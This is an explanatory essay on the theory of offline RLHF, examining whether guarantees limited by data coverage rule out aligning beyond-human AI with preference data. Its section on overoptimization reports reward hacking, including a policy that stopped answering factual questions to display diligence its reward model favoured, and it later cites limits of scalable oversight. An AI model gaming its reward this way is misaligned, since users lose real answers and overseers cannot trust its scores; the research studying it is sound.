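# Whether guarantees limited by data coverage rule out aligning beyond-human AI with preference data

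## Preference data, coverage and the argument for a limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers apply it mostly to large language models, after a first stage of training on ordinary text, to make the models more useful and less harmful. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the systems RLHF helped to train. Much of the method's appeal is that people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one.

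Theorists have proved that a system trained on a fixed collection of preference judgments will do nearly as well as any behaviour that the data represents well. The theorems give no useful bound on how the system compares with other behaviour. That gap looks serious for systems that outperform people, and it raises the question of whether preference data can align them at all, that is, make them behave as people intend.

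### From comparisons to a trained model

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy, a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. RLHF starts from a reference policy, π_ref. In the standard theoretical set-up, developers sample two responses from π_ref for each of many prompts and record which one a person prefers. They then fit a reward model, usually another neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. They fit it by choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Finally, they train the policy to give responses with high predicted reward, usually with a penalty on how far its distribution differs from π_ref's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

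Fitting numbers to choices requires an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) is the reward of response a. If a has reward 3 and b has reward 2, the difference is 1 and people prefer a about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 raises that to about 95%, and equal rewards give 50%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 73%. Fitting uses the formula in reverse, so if 73 of 100 people choose a, the best-fitting difference is about 1. In the theory, the reward in the formula is the true reward r*, which is how good the response really is. This assumes that people make random errors when two responses are close in quality, but still choose the better one more often.

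*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only a dataset collected in advance, from online RLHF, which collects more comparisons during training. The argument for a limit concerns offline RLHF.

### Overoptimization and pessimism

A reward model only estimates true reward, so a policy optimized hard against it will find responses whose scores are too high. This leads to overoptimization, in which predicted reward keeps rising while true reward stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measured this by using a "gold" reward model in place of people, training other reward models on its labels, and optimizing policies against those models. As the policies moved away from their starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for a model trained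 on medical questions with rubric-based scores. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

This can happen even when the judges are good. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) labelled their training pairs with the same gold reward that they later used to measure quality. The two reward models they optimized against agreed with the gold reward on about 80% of unseen pairs. Even so, between 41% and 66% of the gain in predicted reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, which levelled off. The share of plain factual questions that one policy left unanswered rose from 21% to 98%, typically because it explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. Its reward model gave high scores to displays of diligence and did not check facts.

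Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, attribute overoptimization to the policy drifting towards responses that the labelled data does not cover, where the reward model is inaccurate. They draw on pessimism as the remedy, which means scoring each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. Suppose the data places the reward of response A between 0.6 and 0.7, while response B appeared only twice and its reward could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, with a best guess of 0.8. A method that uses best guesses picks B, while a pessimistic method compares the lower bounds, 0.6 and 0.2, and picks A. If B's true reward is 0.9, the pessimistic method has chosen the worse response, and the data will not show this.

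### What the data covers

To turn this into a theorem one needs a number for how well the data represents a given policy π. Huang and colleagues use the coverage coefficient:

C^π = E_π[π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)]

The measure of coverage is the probability of a response a to a prompt x under π divided by its probability under π_ref, averaged over the prompts and over π's own responses. Its lowest possible value is 1, which it takes when π is π_ref.

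Suppose π_ref gives a certain response once in 1,000 samples, and π always gives it. The ratio is 1 divided by 0.001, so C = 1,000. A dataset of 5,000 comparisons on that prompt contains 10,000 sampled responses, so the response appears about ten times. A policy that gives it half the time and otherwise behaves like π_ref has a coefficient of about 251.

Any exact long answer has a tiny probability, so a policy that always wrote one particular essay would have an enormous coefficient even if the essay were ordinary. The kind of response usually matters more than the exact text. If one in 1,000 of π_ref's attempts at a problem is correct, and π gives only the correct attempts, in their original proportions, C is again 1,000, however many different correct texts there are. Averaging over prompts can also mislead. A policy that matches π_ref on 99 of 100 prompts, and on the other always gives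 a response that π_ref gives once in a million samples, has a coefficient of about 10,000.

Learning from data other than preferences also depends on coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows this for the simplest way to judge one policy from another's records, which is to reweight each recorded outcome by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. This works only if the policy that produced the records had some chance of doing what the new one does, and the estimate becomes very noisy when that chance is small.

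Guarantees for pessimistic methods bound how far the learned policy's average true reward can fall below that of a chosen policy, called the comparator. The bound holds with high probability, grows with the comparator's coefficient, C, and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. A proven bound like this, with its probability and assumptions, is a certificate. In the version that Huang and colleagues prove, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is proportional to C, so a comparator with C = 1,000 takes about a thousand times as many as one with C near 1. Pessimistic methods need the data to cover only the comparator, whereas methods that simply maximize the estimated reward generally need data that covers every policy they might choose.

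In the extreme case, π_ref never gives the response and C is infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that consistent improvement is impossible in that case "without further assumptions". An offline learner cannot improve the coverage of the data it is given.

Coverage depends on which responses π_ref samples, not on what people can write. If one in ten of π_ref's attempts produces a proof that no annotator could have found, a policy that always produces such proofs has C = 10. A plain sentence that any annotator could have written has poor coverage if π_ref almost never produces it.

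### The argument

These pieces give an argument for a limit on preference data.

1. A guarantee for a pessimistic method has content only against comparators that the preference data covers.
2. Preference data covers beyond-human behaviour poorly.
3. So nobody can certify from this data that the learned policy matches a beyond-human one.
4. Preference data cannot align a system whose behaviour it cannot certify in this way.

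This argument is a reconstruction, and the closest published one is probably in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about a different kind of system. A quantilizer draws outputs from a base distribution that people trust, such as a model of what humans do, and returns one at random from the best-scoring fraction. The post argues that a smaller fraction makes the system more powerful but weakens its safety guarantee, because the outputs become less likely under the trusted distribution. Coverage is calculated the same way, so a quantilizer that keeps the top 0.1% has a coefficient of 1,000 relative to its base. But the quantilizer's guarantee concerns how much harm an output can do and doesn't involve human comparisons.

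### Better than people can produce, or better than people can judge

"Beyond-human" in step 2 covers two different situations. In the first, a system produces something better than people can, such as a summary or a proof that no available person could write, but a competent reader can still tell that it is better than the alternative. In the second, the system's responses are better than people can reliably judge unaided, so readers shown a better response and a worse one often choose the worse.

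Whether coverage is the problem depends on whether people can judge responses they could not produce. If they can, their labels still track the true reward r*, and only the response itself can be missing from the data. The guarantee applies in full if π_ref samples that response often enough. If people cannot judge the response, it may appear in the data thousands of times with the wrong label. Coverage is then excellent, but the guarantee does not hold for r*, because the labels no longer follow the formula with r* as the reward.

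Casper and colleagues call the judging problem fundamental, meaning that no improved form of RLHF would fully solve it. They cite a 2022 experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, and another in which people overlooked security flaws that coding assistants had introduced. Both experiments involved ordinary tasks and models far weaker than current ones.

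Published claims that RLHF will fail for superhuman systems tend to rest on the limits of human judgment. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says it will fail because humans will not be able to supervise such models reliably. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, in an essay excerpted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), object to rewards based on an expert's judgment of an action before its consequences are seen. Under such rewards, they write, "the agent cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human". Their conclusion is close to step 4, but they do not reach it through steps 1 to 3, and a larger or more varied dataset would not answer their objection.

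### Which steps have support

Step 1 rests on theorems, but these only give upper bounds on the shortfall. When C is very large, the bound is too loose to show whether the learned policy actually does badly. Huang and colleagues call competing with covered policies "effectively the best one can hope for" offline, but that remark goes beyond the bound they prove. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, do prove a ceiling that holds for any way of using the comparisons. In their model, each response's reward is statistically independent of every other's, so the comparisons give no information about a response that nobody compared, and its expected reward is the same as that of a random response. The result depends heavily on this independence assumption, whereas real responses share facts, methods and style, and people compare responses partly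 to learn about similar ones.

Step 2 is an empirical claim whose truth depends on the reference policy. Some evidence suggests that good behaviour is often present but rare. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares base models with further-trained versions on tasks where a model acts over many steps. The further-trained versions succeed more often on a single attempt, but the base models overtake them given enough attempts, and larger models need fewer attempts to do so. A success that appears once in fifty attempts means a coefficient of about 50, which is large but not hopeless. These results don't settle whether the pattern extends to work beyond any person's ability.

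*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), by contrast, supports the worry about rare behaviour. It shows that if the base model does hardly better than uniform guessing on a problem, improving on it may take exponentially many training steps. In the worst case, any algorithm that learns from rewards on final outcomes may need exponentially many reward queries to beat the base model by much. However, this applies to outcome rewards of every kind, not just those based on human preferences.

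Step 2 can also fail outright if π_ref already outperforms people at the task because of its earlier training. π_ref is then itself a beyond-human policy with a coefficient of exactly 1, and the guarantee against it is as strong as such guarantees get. Step 2 is most plausible when the target is far better than anything the current model does. That condition concerns the distance between two models and has no direct connection with human ability.

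Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 only under the unstated assumption that this data supports no kind of guarantee other than the one in step 1. A theorem that measures coverage by the features of responses, instead of response by response, could certify policies that the coefficient C rules out.

Step 4 is also an assumption, and a much larger one, because it treats alignment as impossible wherever it hasn't been proved. Developers have trained the systems in wide use without guarantees of this kind, and according to Huang and colleagues' analysis, the usual KL penalty is too weak to provide one. Those systems have known faults, but nobody would say that preference data failed to align them at all. Step 4 also assumes that "preference data" means a fixed set of comparisons by unaided people, but developers can collect other kinds of data.

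There is another possible argument for the conclusion of step 4. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that comparisons can lead to a badly suboptimal model even when they are unlimited, free of noise and collected during training, because a comparison records which response is better but not by how much. Suppose a thorough approach loses narrowly on two questions out of three and wins by a huge margin on the third. If the model cannot tell in advance which question it faces, it has to use one approach for all three, and comparisons favour the other approach two to one, even though the thorough one is better on average. In the paper's theoretical setting, the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies available to the model. This limit on preference data would remain even with perfect coverage, so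 it does not support steps 1 to 3.

### The replies

Several replies to the argument are available, and they attack different steps.

- A reward model may rank unfamiliar responses correctly when their value depends on features that the data does contain, and *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that under such a condition the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples.
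- A guarantee of doing no worse than a good baseline may be enough: Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove that their pessimistic agent approaches at least its mentor's level, and they expect it to exceed a human mentor modestly.
- Developers can collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, which moves the coverage along with the policy, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports diminishing gains from repeated rounds.
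- The argument may blame the wrong thing, since labels can be systematically wrong on exactly the hard prompts, a case that Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, models, and better coverage does not correct them.
- AI assistance may let people judge responses that they could not judge alone, though Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, puts the success rate at about 52% for debate and below 14% for three other oversight games when the overseen system is much the stronger.
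- Trained models may do well beyond their data whether or not anyone has a proof that they will, which is a matter for experiments.
- On tasks where a program can check the answer, developers can train on the program's verdict and do without human comparisons of each response.

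## Theorems about fixed data: what they certify and what they leave open

Step 1 of the argument is that guarantees for pessimistic methods are informative only against comparators the data covers. This follows from a short proof, which shows where coverage enters and what the resulting bound rules out.

### Why only the comparator's uncertainty matters

Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for the learner's estimate of it. Suppose the learner also has a margin of error w(π) for every policy, and that with high probability all the estimates lie within their margins at once. A pessimistic learner picks the policy π̂ with the largest lower bound, Ĵ(π) − w(π). Then for any comparator π*:

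J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − w(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − w(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2w(π*)

The outer two inequalities hold because each estimate is within its margin of the true value, and the middle one holds because π̂ has the largest lower bound. So π̂ falls short of π* by at most 2w(π*), which does not depend on how uncertain the learner is about π̂.

A learner that picks the policy with the largest estimate, π̂, gets a bound of w(π*) + w(π̂) instead. Overoptimization makes w(π̂) large. If the margin is 0.05 for the comparator π* and 0.6 for π̂, the pessimistic learner's shortfall is at most 0.1, while the other learner's could be 0.65.

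The margin w depends on coverage. A reward model fitted to comparisons of π_ref's responses is accurate on average over those responses, with mean squared error ε² (strictly, in reward differences). If π gives a response 50 times as often as π_ref does, an error on that response counts 50 times as much in π's average. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds π's average error by √(C·ε²), where C is π's coverage coefficient. Since ε² shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n comparisons, w is roughly √(C/n).

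### Pessimism through a χ² penalty

Nobody knows how to compute w(π) faithfully for a large neural network. Huang and colleagues get around this with a penalty that stands in for it, in a method they call χ²-preference optimization (χPO). For any positive number β,

√(C·ε²) ≤ βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy comes out best. Subtracting a multiple of βC from each policy's estimated reward therefore serves the same purpose as subtracting its margin of error. C equals 1 + 2D_χ², where D_χ² is the χ²-divergence between π and π_ref, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, so penalizing that divergence is a form of pessimism.

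The usual KL penalty averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, while χ² averages the ratio itself, and the logarithm grows much more slowly than the margin of error. If one policy always gives a response that has a one-in-a-thousand chance under π_ref, and another always gives a response that has a one-in-a-million chance, the margin of error is about 32 times larger for the second policy, but its KL penalty is only twice as large. With rewards between 0 and R_max, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β can make a response up to e^(R_max/β) times as likely as it was under π_ref. Adding the χ² term reduces that limit to about 1 + R_max/β. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

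Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, by replacing the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β·log(π/π_ref). χPO uses β·(π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)) instead, which is a one-line change in code.

Huang and colleagues give an example with one prompt and four responses. π_ref gives a safe response, with reward 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The fourth response has reward 0 and the remaining probability. All of this is known except which rare response is the good one. With n = 1,000 comparisons, about 13.5% of datasets contain neither rare response, and the fitted reward model may then rate the wrong one higher. When that happens, DPO with β = 0.05 gives the bad rare response about 96% of the time. With the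 same reward model and β, χPO gives it about 0.5% of the time and otherwise almost always gives the safe response. A larger β would prevent DPO's failure here, but no β does in a two-prompt version of the example. In that version, DPO's shortfall can shrink no faster than 1/log n, compared with 1/√n for χPO.

A small summarization experiment also supports this. Under a standard setting, the two methods performed about equally. GPT-4o judged χPO's summaries better than the reference summaries 56.5% of the time, and DPO's 55.8%. With a penalty ten times weaker and four passes over the data, χPO still beat the reference summaries 51.6% of the time, and DPO 0.5%. The experiment used a version of χPO with a modified formula and two extra settings to tune, so it did not test exactly the algorithm in the theorem.

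### The guarantee and its price

The theorem for χPO bounds the shortfall against any comparator π*, with probability at least 1 − δ, once β has been tuned to that comparator:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ c · V_max · e^(2R_max) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

Here c is a constant, and |Π| is the number of policies that the network can represent. The result assumes the standard set-up, in which pairs are sampled from π_ref and choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and it needs two further assumptions. First, the network can represent the policy that would be best under the penalty if r* were known, which Huang and colleagues show is equivalent to being able to represent r*. Second, the reward differences implied by any policy in Π stay within V_max. Being able to represent r* is a strong assumption on a beyond-human task, because the network must be able to express what makes a response good even where no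 person can tell.

Leaving out everything except coverage and accuracy, the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε is

n ≈ C/ε²

For C = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the number of comparisons is 100,000, which a developer could afford. For C = 10⁹ and the same ε, it is 10¹¹, or more than ten for every person alive.

These figures leave out large factors. With R_max = 1 and V_max = 2, the constants in the paper's appendix multiply them by roughly a million, before counting the logarithm. The term e^(2R_max) also grows quickly, and Huang and colleagues regard it as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, people choose a response that is 5 points better than another 99.3% of the time, so even many comparisons do little to distinguish a lead of 5 from a lead of 8. This problem arises for responses that are far better than anything else in the data.

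The bound also grows with the size of the network. The summarization experiment used a model with about a billion parameters and 92,900 training pairs. If every setting of a billion 16-bit numbers counts as a separate policy, log|Π| is about 11 billion. The square root in the bound is then about 345 even when C = 1, with π_ref itself as the comparator. Since rewards run from 0 to 1, the theorem taken literally certifies nothing useful even about this small summarizer. Finer measures of complexity could give much smaller figures than this crude count, but the theorem is best read as a statement about how the need for data grows with C.

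The difficulty of tuning β can raise the data requirement further. The best β depends on the comparator's coefficient and on quantities nobody can observe. Huang and colleagues prove that one value of β works for all comparators, but they say it is unclear how to find it from data. A β chosen without this knowledge gives a bound in which C² replaces C. For C = 1,000, the requirement then rises from 100,000 comparisons to 100 million.

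### The bound is not a ceiling

The theorem's formula limits how far π̂ can fall below π* but not how far it might rise above π*. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a system trained on fixed preference data can do no better than its data.

Covered comparators can also be far better than the average response. Suppose that π_ref gives a correct proof in one attempt out of 100, and that a correct proof is worth 1 and anything else 0. A policy that gives only the correct attempts has C = 100. Leaving out constants again, 10,000 comparisons are enough to certify a policy that succeeds at least 90% of the time, starting from a model that succeeds 1% of the time. If no person could have written those proofs, this is a certificate for a beyond-human system. (The opposite end of the range has its uses as well: taking π_ref itself as the comparator, with C = 1, gives a guarantee of not falling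 far below the starting point.)

The best performance that the bound can certify also rises as the data grows. The bound covers every comparator whose coefficient is small enough for the amount of data, and ten times as many comparisons allow coefficients ten times as large. The size of the gain depends on how quality varies among π_ref's responses. If quality follows a bell curve, a policy that draws from the best thousandth of responses averages 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and one that draws from the best billionth averages about 6.2. A million times as many comparisons would therefore not quite double the gain. The increase could be much greater if the distribution has a heavier upper tail, where a few responses are far better than the rest.

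### Two worlds with the same data

The theorem is better read as a limit on what anyone can certify, as a small example shows. A learner has two options. The first is worth 0.6, and the data covers it thoroughly. The second never appears in the data, and it is worth 0.9 in one possible world and 0.1 in the other. The dataset is identical in both worlds, so any learner must behave the same way in both.

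Let q be the probability that the learner chooses the unseen option. In the good world the best choice is worth 0.9, and the learner falls short of it by 0.3(1 − q) on average. In the bad world the best choice is worth 0.6, and the average shortfall is 0.5q. Raising q reduces the first shortfall and increases the second, so the worst case is smallest when the two are equal, at q = 0.375, where both are 0.1875. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller worst-case shortfall, no matter how many more comparisons of the same kind it receives.

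A pessimistic learner compares 0.6 with 0.1, the lowest value the unseen option could have, and always chooses the known option, so it sets q = 0 rather than 0.375. Its worst-case shortfall is therefore 0.3, which is worse than the randomizing learner's. But it never does worse than the known option, whereas the randomizing learner loses 0.1875 against that option in the bad world.

Although the theorem sets no upper limit on performance, a pessimistic learner in effect imposes one, getting 0.6 in both worlds even though 0.9 was available in one of them. χPO does this by design, because its penalty caps how much more likely any response can become. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, its target policy gives a one-in-a-million response at most about 11 times in a million, however good the response is. Developers can raise the cap by lowering β, but they need more data to do so safely.

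Whether refusing is sensible depends on things outside the dataset. Somebody who thinks the good world is more than 62.5% likely does better on average by taking the unseen option. That belief may well be right, and the resulting system may perform superbly, but they will have no certificate for it. This is a small example of the gap between steps 3 and 4 of the argument. The example also depends on both worlds being possible given everything the learner knows. The learner could begin to distinguish them with a single new comparison that included the unseen option, or by knowing that reward is a linear function of features the two options share.

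The example has only two options, one of them with no coverage at all. A result in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) covers the cases in between. It concerns a single prompt and a learner that can sample from a base model as often as it likes and score the samples with an imperfect reward model. Let ε²_RM be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses. For any algorithm, and any coverage level C* of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a case in which the algorithm falls short of a comparator with coefficient at most C* by at least

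¼ · √(C* · ε²_RM)

This is because the average error can be small even when the error on a rare kind of response is large. Suppose a reward model is wrong by 0.3 about a kind of response that makes up one in 1,000 samples, and exactly right about all the others. Its root-mean-square error, ε_RM, is only about 0.0095. But a policy that produces only that kind of response has an error of 0.3 every time, which is exactly √(1,000 · ε²_RM).

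This lower bound has the same form as the upper bounds for pessimistic methods, so the dependence on coverage isn't an artifact of their proofs. It still doesn't settle the matter. Huang, Block and colleagues state it in terms of the reward model's error on one prompt, so it does not translate directly into a number of comparisons. It also describes only the worst case. For each algorithm, there is some combination of true reward and reward model on which it does badly, but the combinations that arise in practice may be much easier.

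### Recombining steps

The coefficient C treats each complete response as a single choice. For tasks with many steps, that can make the data look far poorer than it is.

Suppose a task has ten independent choices, each with one right and one wrong option, and π_ref chooses at random. It gets all ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average, so a policy that always gets them right has C = 1,024. But the data covers each right choice well, because π_ref makes it half the time. A per-step coefficient, which measures how much more often the comparator takes an action in a given situation than π_ref does, is only 2. With 30 choices, the whole-sequence coefficient is about 10⁹, while the per-step coefficient is still 2. A learner that works out which option is right at each step can produce a sequence that appears nowhere in its data.

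Jiang and Xie use a task like this, with one state and two actions, to criticize the reweighting method described earlier. Because every sequence keeps passing through the same state, a moderately large dataset holds all the information needed to judge any policy in the task. Yet reweighting whole sequences requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves that comparisons between whole attempts, with no marks for individual steps, can be enough for this. The proof assumes that an attempt's value is the sum of its steps' rewards, that choices between attempts follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the learner's models are rich enough to represent the rewards and the values that follow from them. A pessimistic method then has a shortfall that scales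 as H²·√(C/n), where H is the number of steps and C is now the per-step coefficient. Ignoring constants, getting within 10% of the maximum total on the 30-choice task takes about 180,000 comparisons by this formula, against 10¹¹ by the whole-sequence formula. The comparison model's constants could be large for long tasks, since total rewards then vary widely and comparisons saturate.

Much depends on an attempt's score being the sum of its step scores. Ren and Xie also study tasks where an attempt scores 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, as with a proof that a single false step ruins. When each attempt carries only that score, any offline learner may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even with a per-step coefficient of 2. For H = 30 steps, their bound is about 270 million attempts for an expected shortfall below 1/8. Nearly every attempt scores 0, and the learner can't tell from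 a 0 which step went wrong. People who can recognize partial progress would supply more information, but their judgments would no longer be all-or-nothing.

The per-step coefficient is 2 only under a second condition, that the state does not record earlier choices. Language models do not meet this condition automatically, because the state in text generation is usually defined as the prompt plus everything written so far. To be in the right state at the tenth choice, a policy must already have made nine right choices, which π_ref does once in 512 attempts. The per-step coefficient at the last step is then 1,024 again, so measuring coverage per step gains nothing. Huang and colleagues therefore use whole-response coverage when they apply χPO to text written token by token.

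Recombination therefore requires some way of treating different histories as the same situation. A mathematician can use a lemma no matter how it was proved, and a programmer can call a function without reading its code. If a model has learned to treat its own partial work this way, C may greatly overstate how far a good policy is from the data. The theorem for whole responses does not account for this, so it can make step 2 look stronger than it is.

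### When preferences go in circles

Everything so far assumes that a single reward r* underlies people's choices. Under that assumption preferences are transitive, meaning that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they tend to prefer A to C. Real preferences may not be transitive, particularly when a dataset pools many people who care about different things. If they aren't, no single reward can describe them, and "best response" needs another definition. A common one is the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. Since any policy ties with itself, no opponent is preferred to a minimax winner more than half the time.

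With preferences of this general kind, the guarantee against covered comparators no longer holds. Huang and colleagues prove this with another pair of worlds. There are four responses, a, b, c and d, and π_ref never gives d. In both worlds people are evenly split between any two of a, b and c, so the data is the same. In the first world people always prefer c to d and d to b, and they are split between a and d. In the second they always prefer d to both a and c, and they are split between b and d. So a is a minimax winner in the first world and b in the second, and the data can cover both with a coefficient of only 2. But a loses to d in the second world and b loses to d in the first, and the data can't be used to tell the worlds apart. Huang and colleagues measure failure by a gap that is 0 for a minimax winner and can reach 2. However much data it has, any algorithm has an expected gap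 of at least 1/8 in one of the worlds.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each response has a single value, which the learner can estimate from comparisons with other covered responses. Without that model, how good a response is depends on how it compares with every other possible response, including those nobody has sampled, so covering the comparator is no longer enough. Step 1 of the argument therefore overstates what preference data can guarantee in this case.

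Weaker guarantees are still possible. A version of χPO that trains against its own earlier policies works if, for any policy, the data covers some rival that does nearly as well against it as the best rival would. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, note that earlier pessimistic methods have trouble with circular preferences when the data has systematic gaps. They change the goal by considering only rivals whose responses the data-collecting policy could have produced, and their learned policy is provably preferable to any such rival. In the four-response example, this means leaving d out, which makes a, b and c equally good answers but leaves open whether people would have preferred d.

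## Theorems about generalising through shared features

A guarantee that measures coverage by the features of responses could avoid step 3 of the argument. Someone who has compared hundreds of proofs has learned general lessons about proofs, such as that a gap in the reasoning matters more than clumsy notation. If quality depends on such features in a stable way, comparisons of ordinary proofs can support a judgment about a proof that π_ref never produces.

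### Learning weights

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove the basic theorem of this kind. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features:

r*(x, a) = θ₁·φ₁(x, a) + … + θ_d·φ_d(x, a)

For a language model, the features φ are usually the numbers that a pretrained network computes just before its last layer. The weights θ are unknown. The algorithm, pessimistic maximum likelihood, has three steps:

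1. Find the weights θ̂ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. Build a confidence set around θ̂ that contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. The set is narrow in directions where the compared responses often differed and wide in directions where they rarely did.
3. Score each policy by the lowest average reward that any weights in the set would give it, and return the policy with the highest score.

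Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the algorithm measures everything from a fixed reference point v in feature space, such as the features of a typical response. If the compared responses differ in every direction, the theorem bounds the shortfall against any comparator π*, with probability at least 1 − δ:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ c · κ · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)), where κ = ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄(π*) − v)‖

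Here φ̄(π*) is the comparator's average feature vector, and the matrix Σ measures how much the compared responses differed in each direction. The number γ gets very small when rewards can be large, for the same reason that e^(2R_max) appeared in the bound for χPO. The coverage term κ is the distance from v to φ̄(π*), in units of how much the compared responses typically differed in that direction. It does not depend on how often π_ref produces the comparator's responses.

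The size of the network also no longer affects the bound. The χPO bound contained log|Π|, which was about 11 billion for a billion-parameter model. If developers freeze a network with 4,096 features and fit only the weights on those features, the corresponding figure is 4,096.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. When d is above 6 and there is enough data, every algorithm falls short by at least a constant times Λ·√(d/n) on some problem with a coverage term of at most Λ. Using the comparisons more cleverly therefore can't improve on this dependence in the worst case.

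### A best response that nobody compared

One of their examples has four responses and, in effect, two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| a₂ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between a₁ and a₂, and the last is between a₂ and a₃. The best response, a₄, never appears, so its coefficient C is infinite.

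A learner that chooses by the fitted weights alone does badly here. In the single comparison between a₂ and a₃, people choose the worse response, a₂, about 27% of the time. When they do, the fitted weight on feature 1 is positive, and the learner picks a₁ or a₂, losing at least 1. Further comparisons of a₁ with a₂ do not correct this, and the expected shortfall is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

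The pessimistic learner lowers its value estimates for a₁ and a₂ because the data contains little information about feature 1. Feature 2 is the only difference between a₁ and a₂, so the learner can estimate its weight well from the data, and that weight is all it needs to value a₄. The coverage term for a₄ is close to 1, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

### Distance and direction

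Suppose quality depends on correctness and clarity, and compared responses typically differ by one unit in each, independently. Let v be the average response. A response one unit above average on both has κ = √2, or about 1.4, and one three units above average on both has κ = 3√2, or about 4.2. The error is proportional to κ/√n, so the second response needs nine times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, for example 90,000 instead of 10,000.

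Measuring coverage by individual responses gives a much larger number than measuring it by features. In the previous section's bell-curve example, the policy that draws from the best billionth of π_ref's responses had C = 10⁹ and averaged about 6.2 standard deviations above the mean. If quality is proportional to a single known feature, two random responses typically differ by about 1.4 standard deviations on that feature, so κ is about 6.2/1.4, or 4.4. C is then replaced by κ², which is about 19.

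The direction in which a response differs from the data matters as well as the distance. In real data the correct responses may nearly always be the clear ones, which makes it hard to tell whether people value correctness or clarity. Suppose the differences in correctness and clarity between compared responses have a correlation of 0.98. A response that is three units more correct but three units less clear, such as a correct proof that is very hard to follow, then takes about 100 times as many comparisons to judge as accurately as one that is three units better on both. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) points out that such guarantees can be weak even when π_ref gives every possible response some of the time.

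If there is a third feature, originality, on which the compared responses never differed, every weight on it fits the data equally well. If the learner knows only that this weight lies between −1 and 1, a response with two units of originality has a margin of error of 2 from that feature alone, which is too wide for a useful certificate and doesn't shrink with more such comparisons.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach from linear rewards to any class of reward functions, including neural networks. They measure coverage by the worst-case ratio, over all functions in the class, of a function's error on the comparator to its error on the data. If the class contains every possible function, coverage can be as bad as a ratio of probabilities like the one in C. Excluding functions from the class can make it much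 better. Coverage therefore depends on both the dataset and which reward functions the learner ruled out before seeing any data.

### When the true reward is not in the class

As with χPO, the true reward must be among the functions the learner considers, a condition called realizability.

Suppose the thoroughness of responses in the data ranges from 0 to 1, and the reward equals the thoroughness over that range. Beyond 1, extra material gets in the reader's way and the reward falls by 1 for each further unit, so a response with thoroughness 3 has a reward of −1. With enough comparisons, the confidence set for the weight might run from 0.99 to 1.01. The pessimistic score is then 0.99 for a response with thoroughness 1 and 2.97 for one with thoroughness 3, so the algorithm picks the second. The general bound for pessimistic learners implies that the second response's reward is at most 0.02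 below the first's, but it is 2 below. More comparisons of the same kind would only narrow the set around the same weight, and no test on the data would reveal the problem, because the linear model is exactly right wherever there is data.

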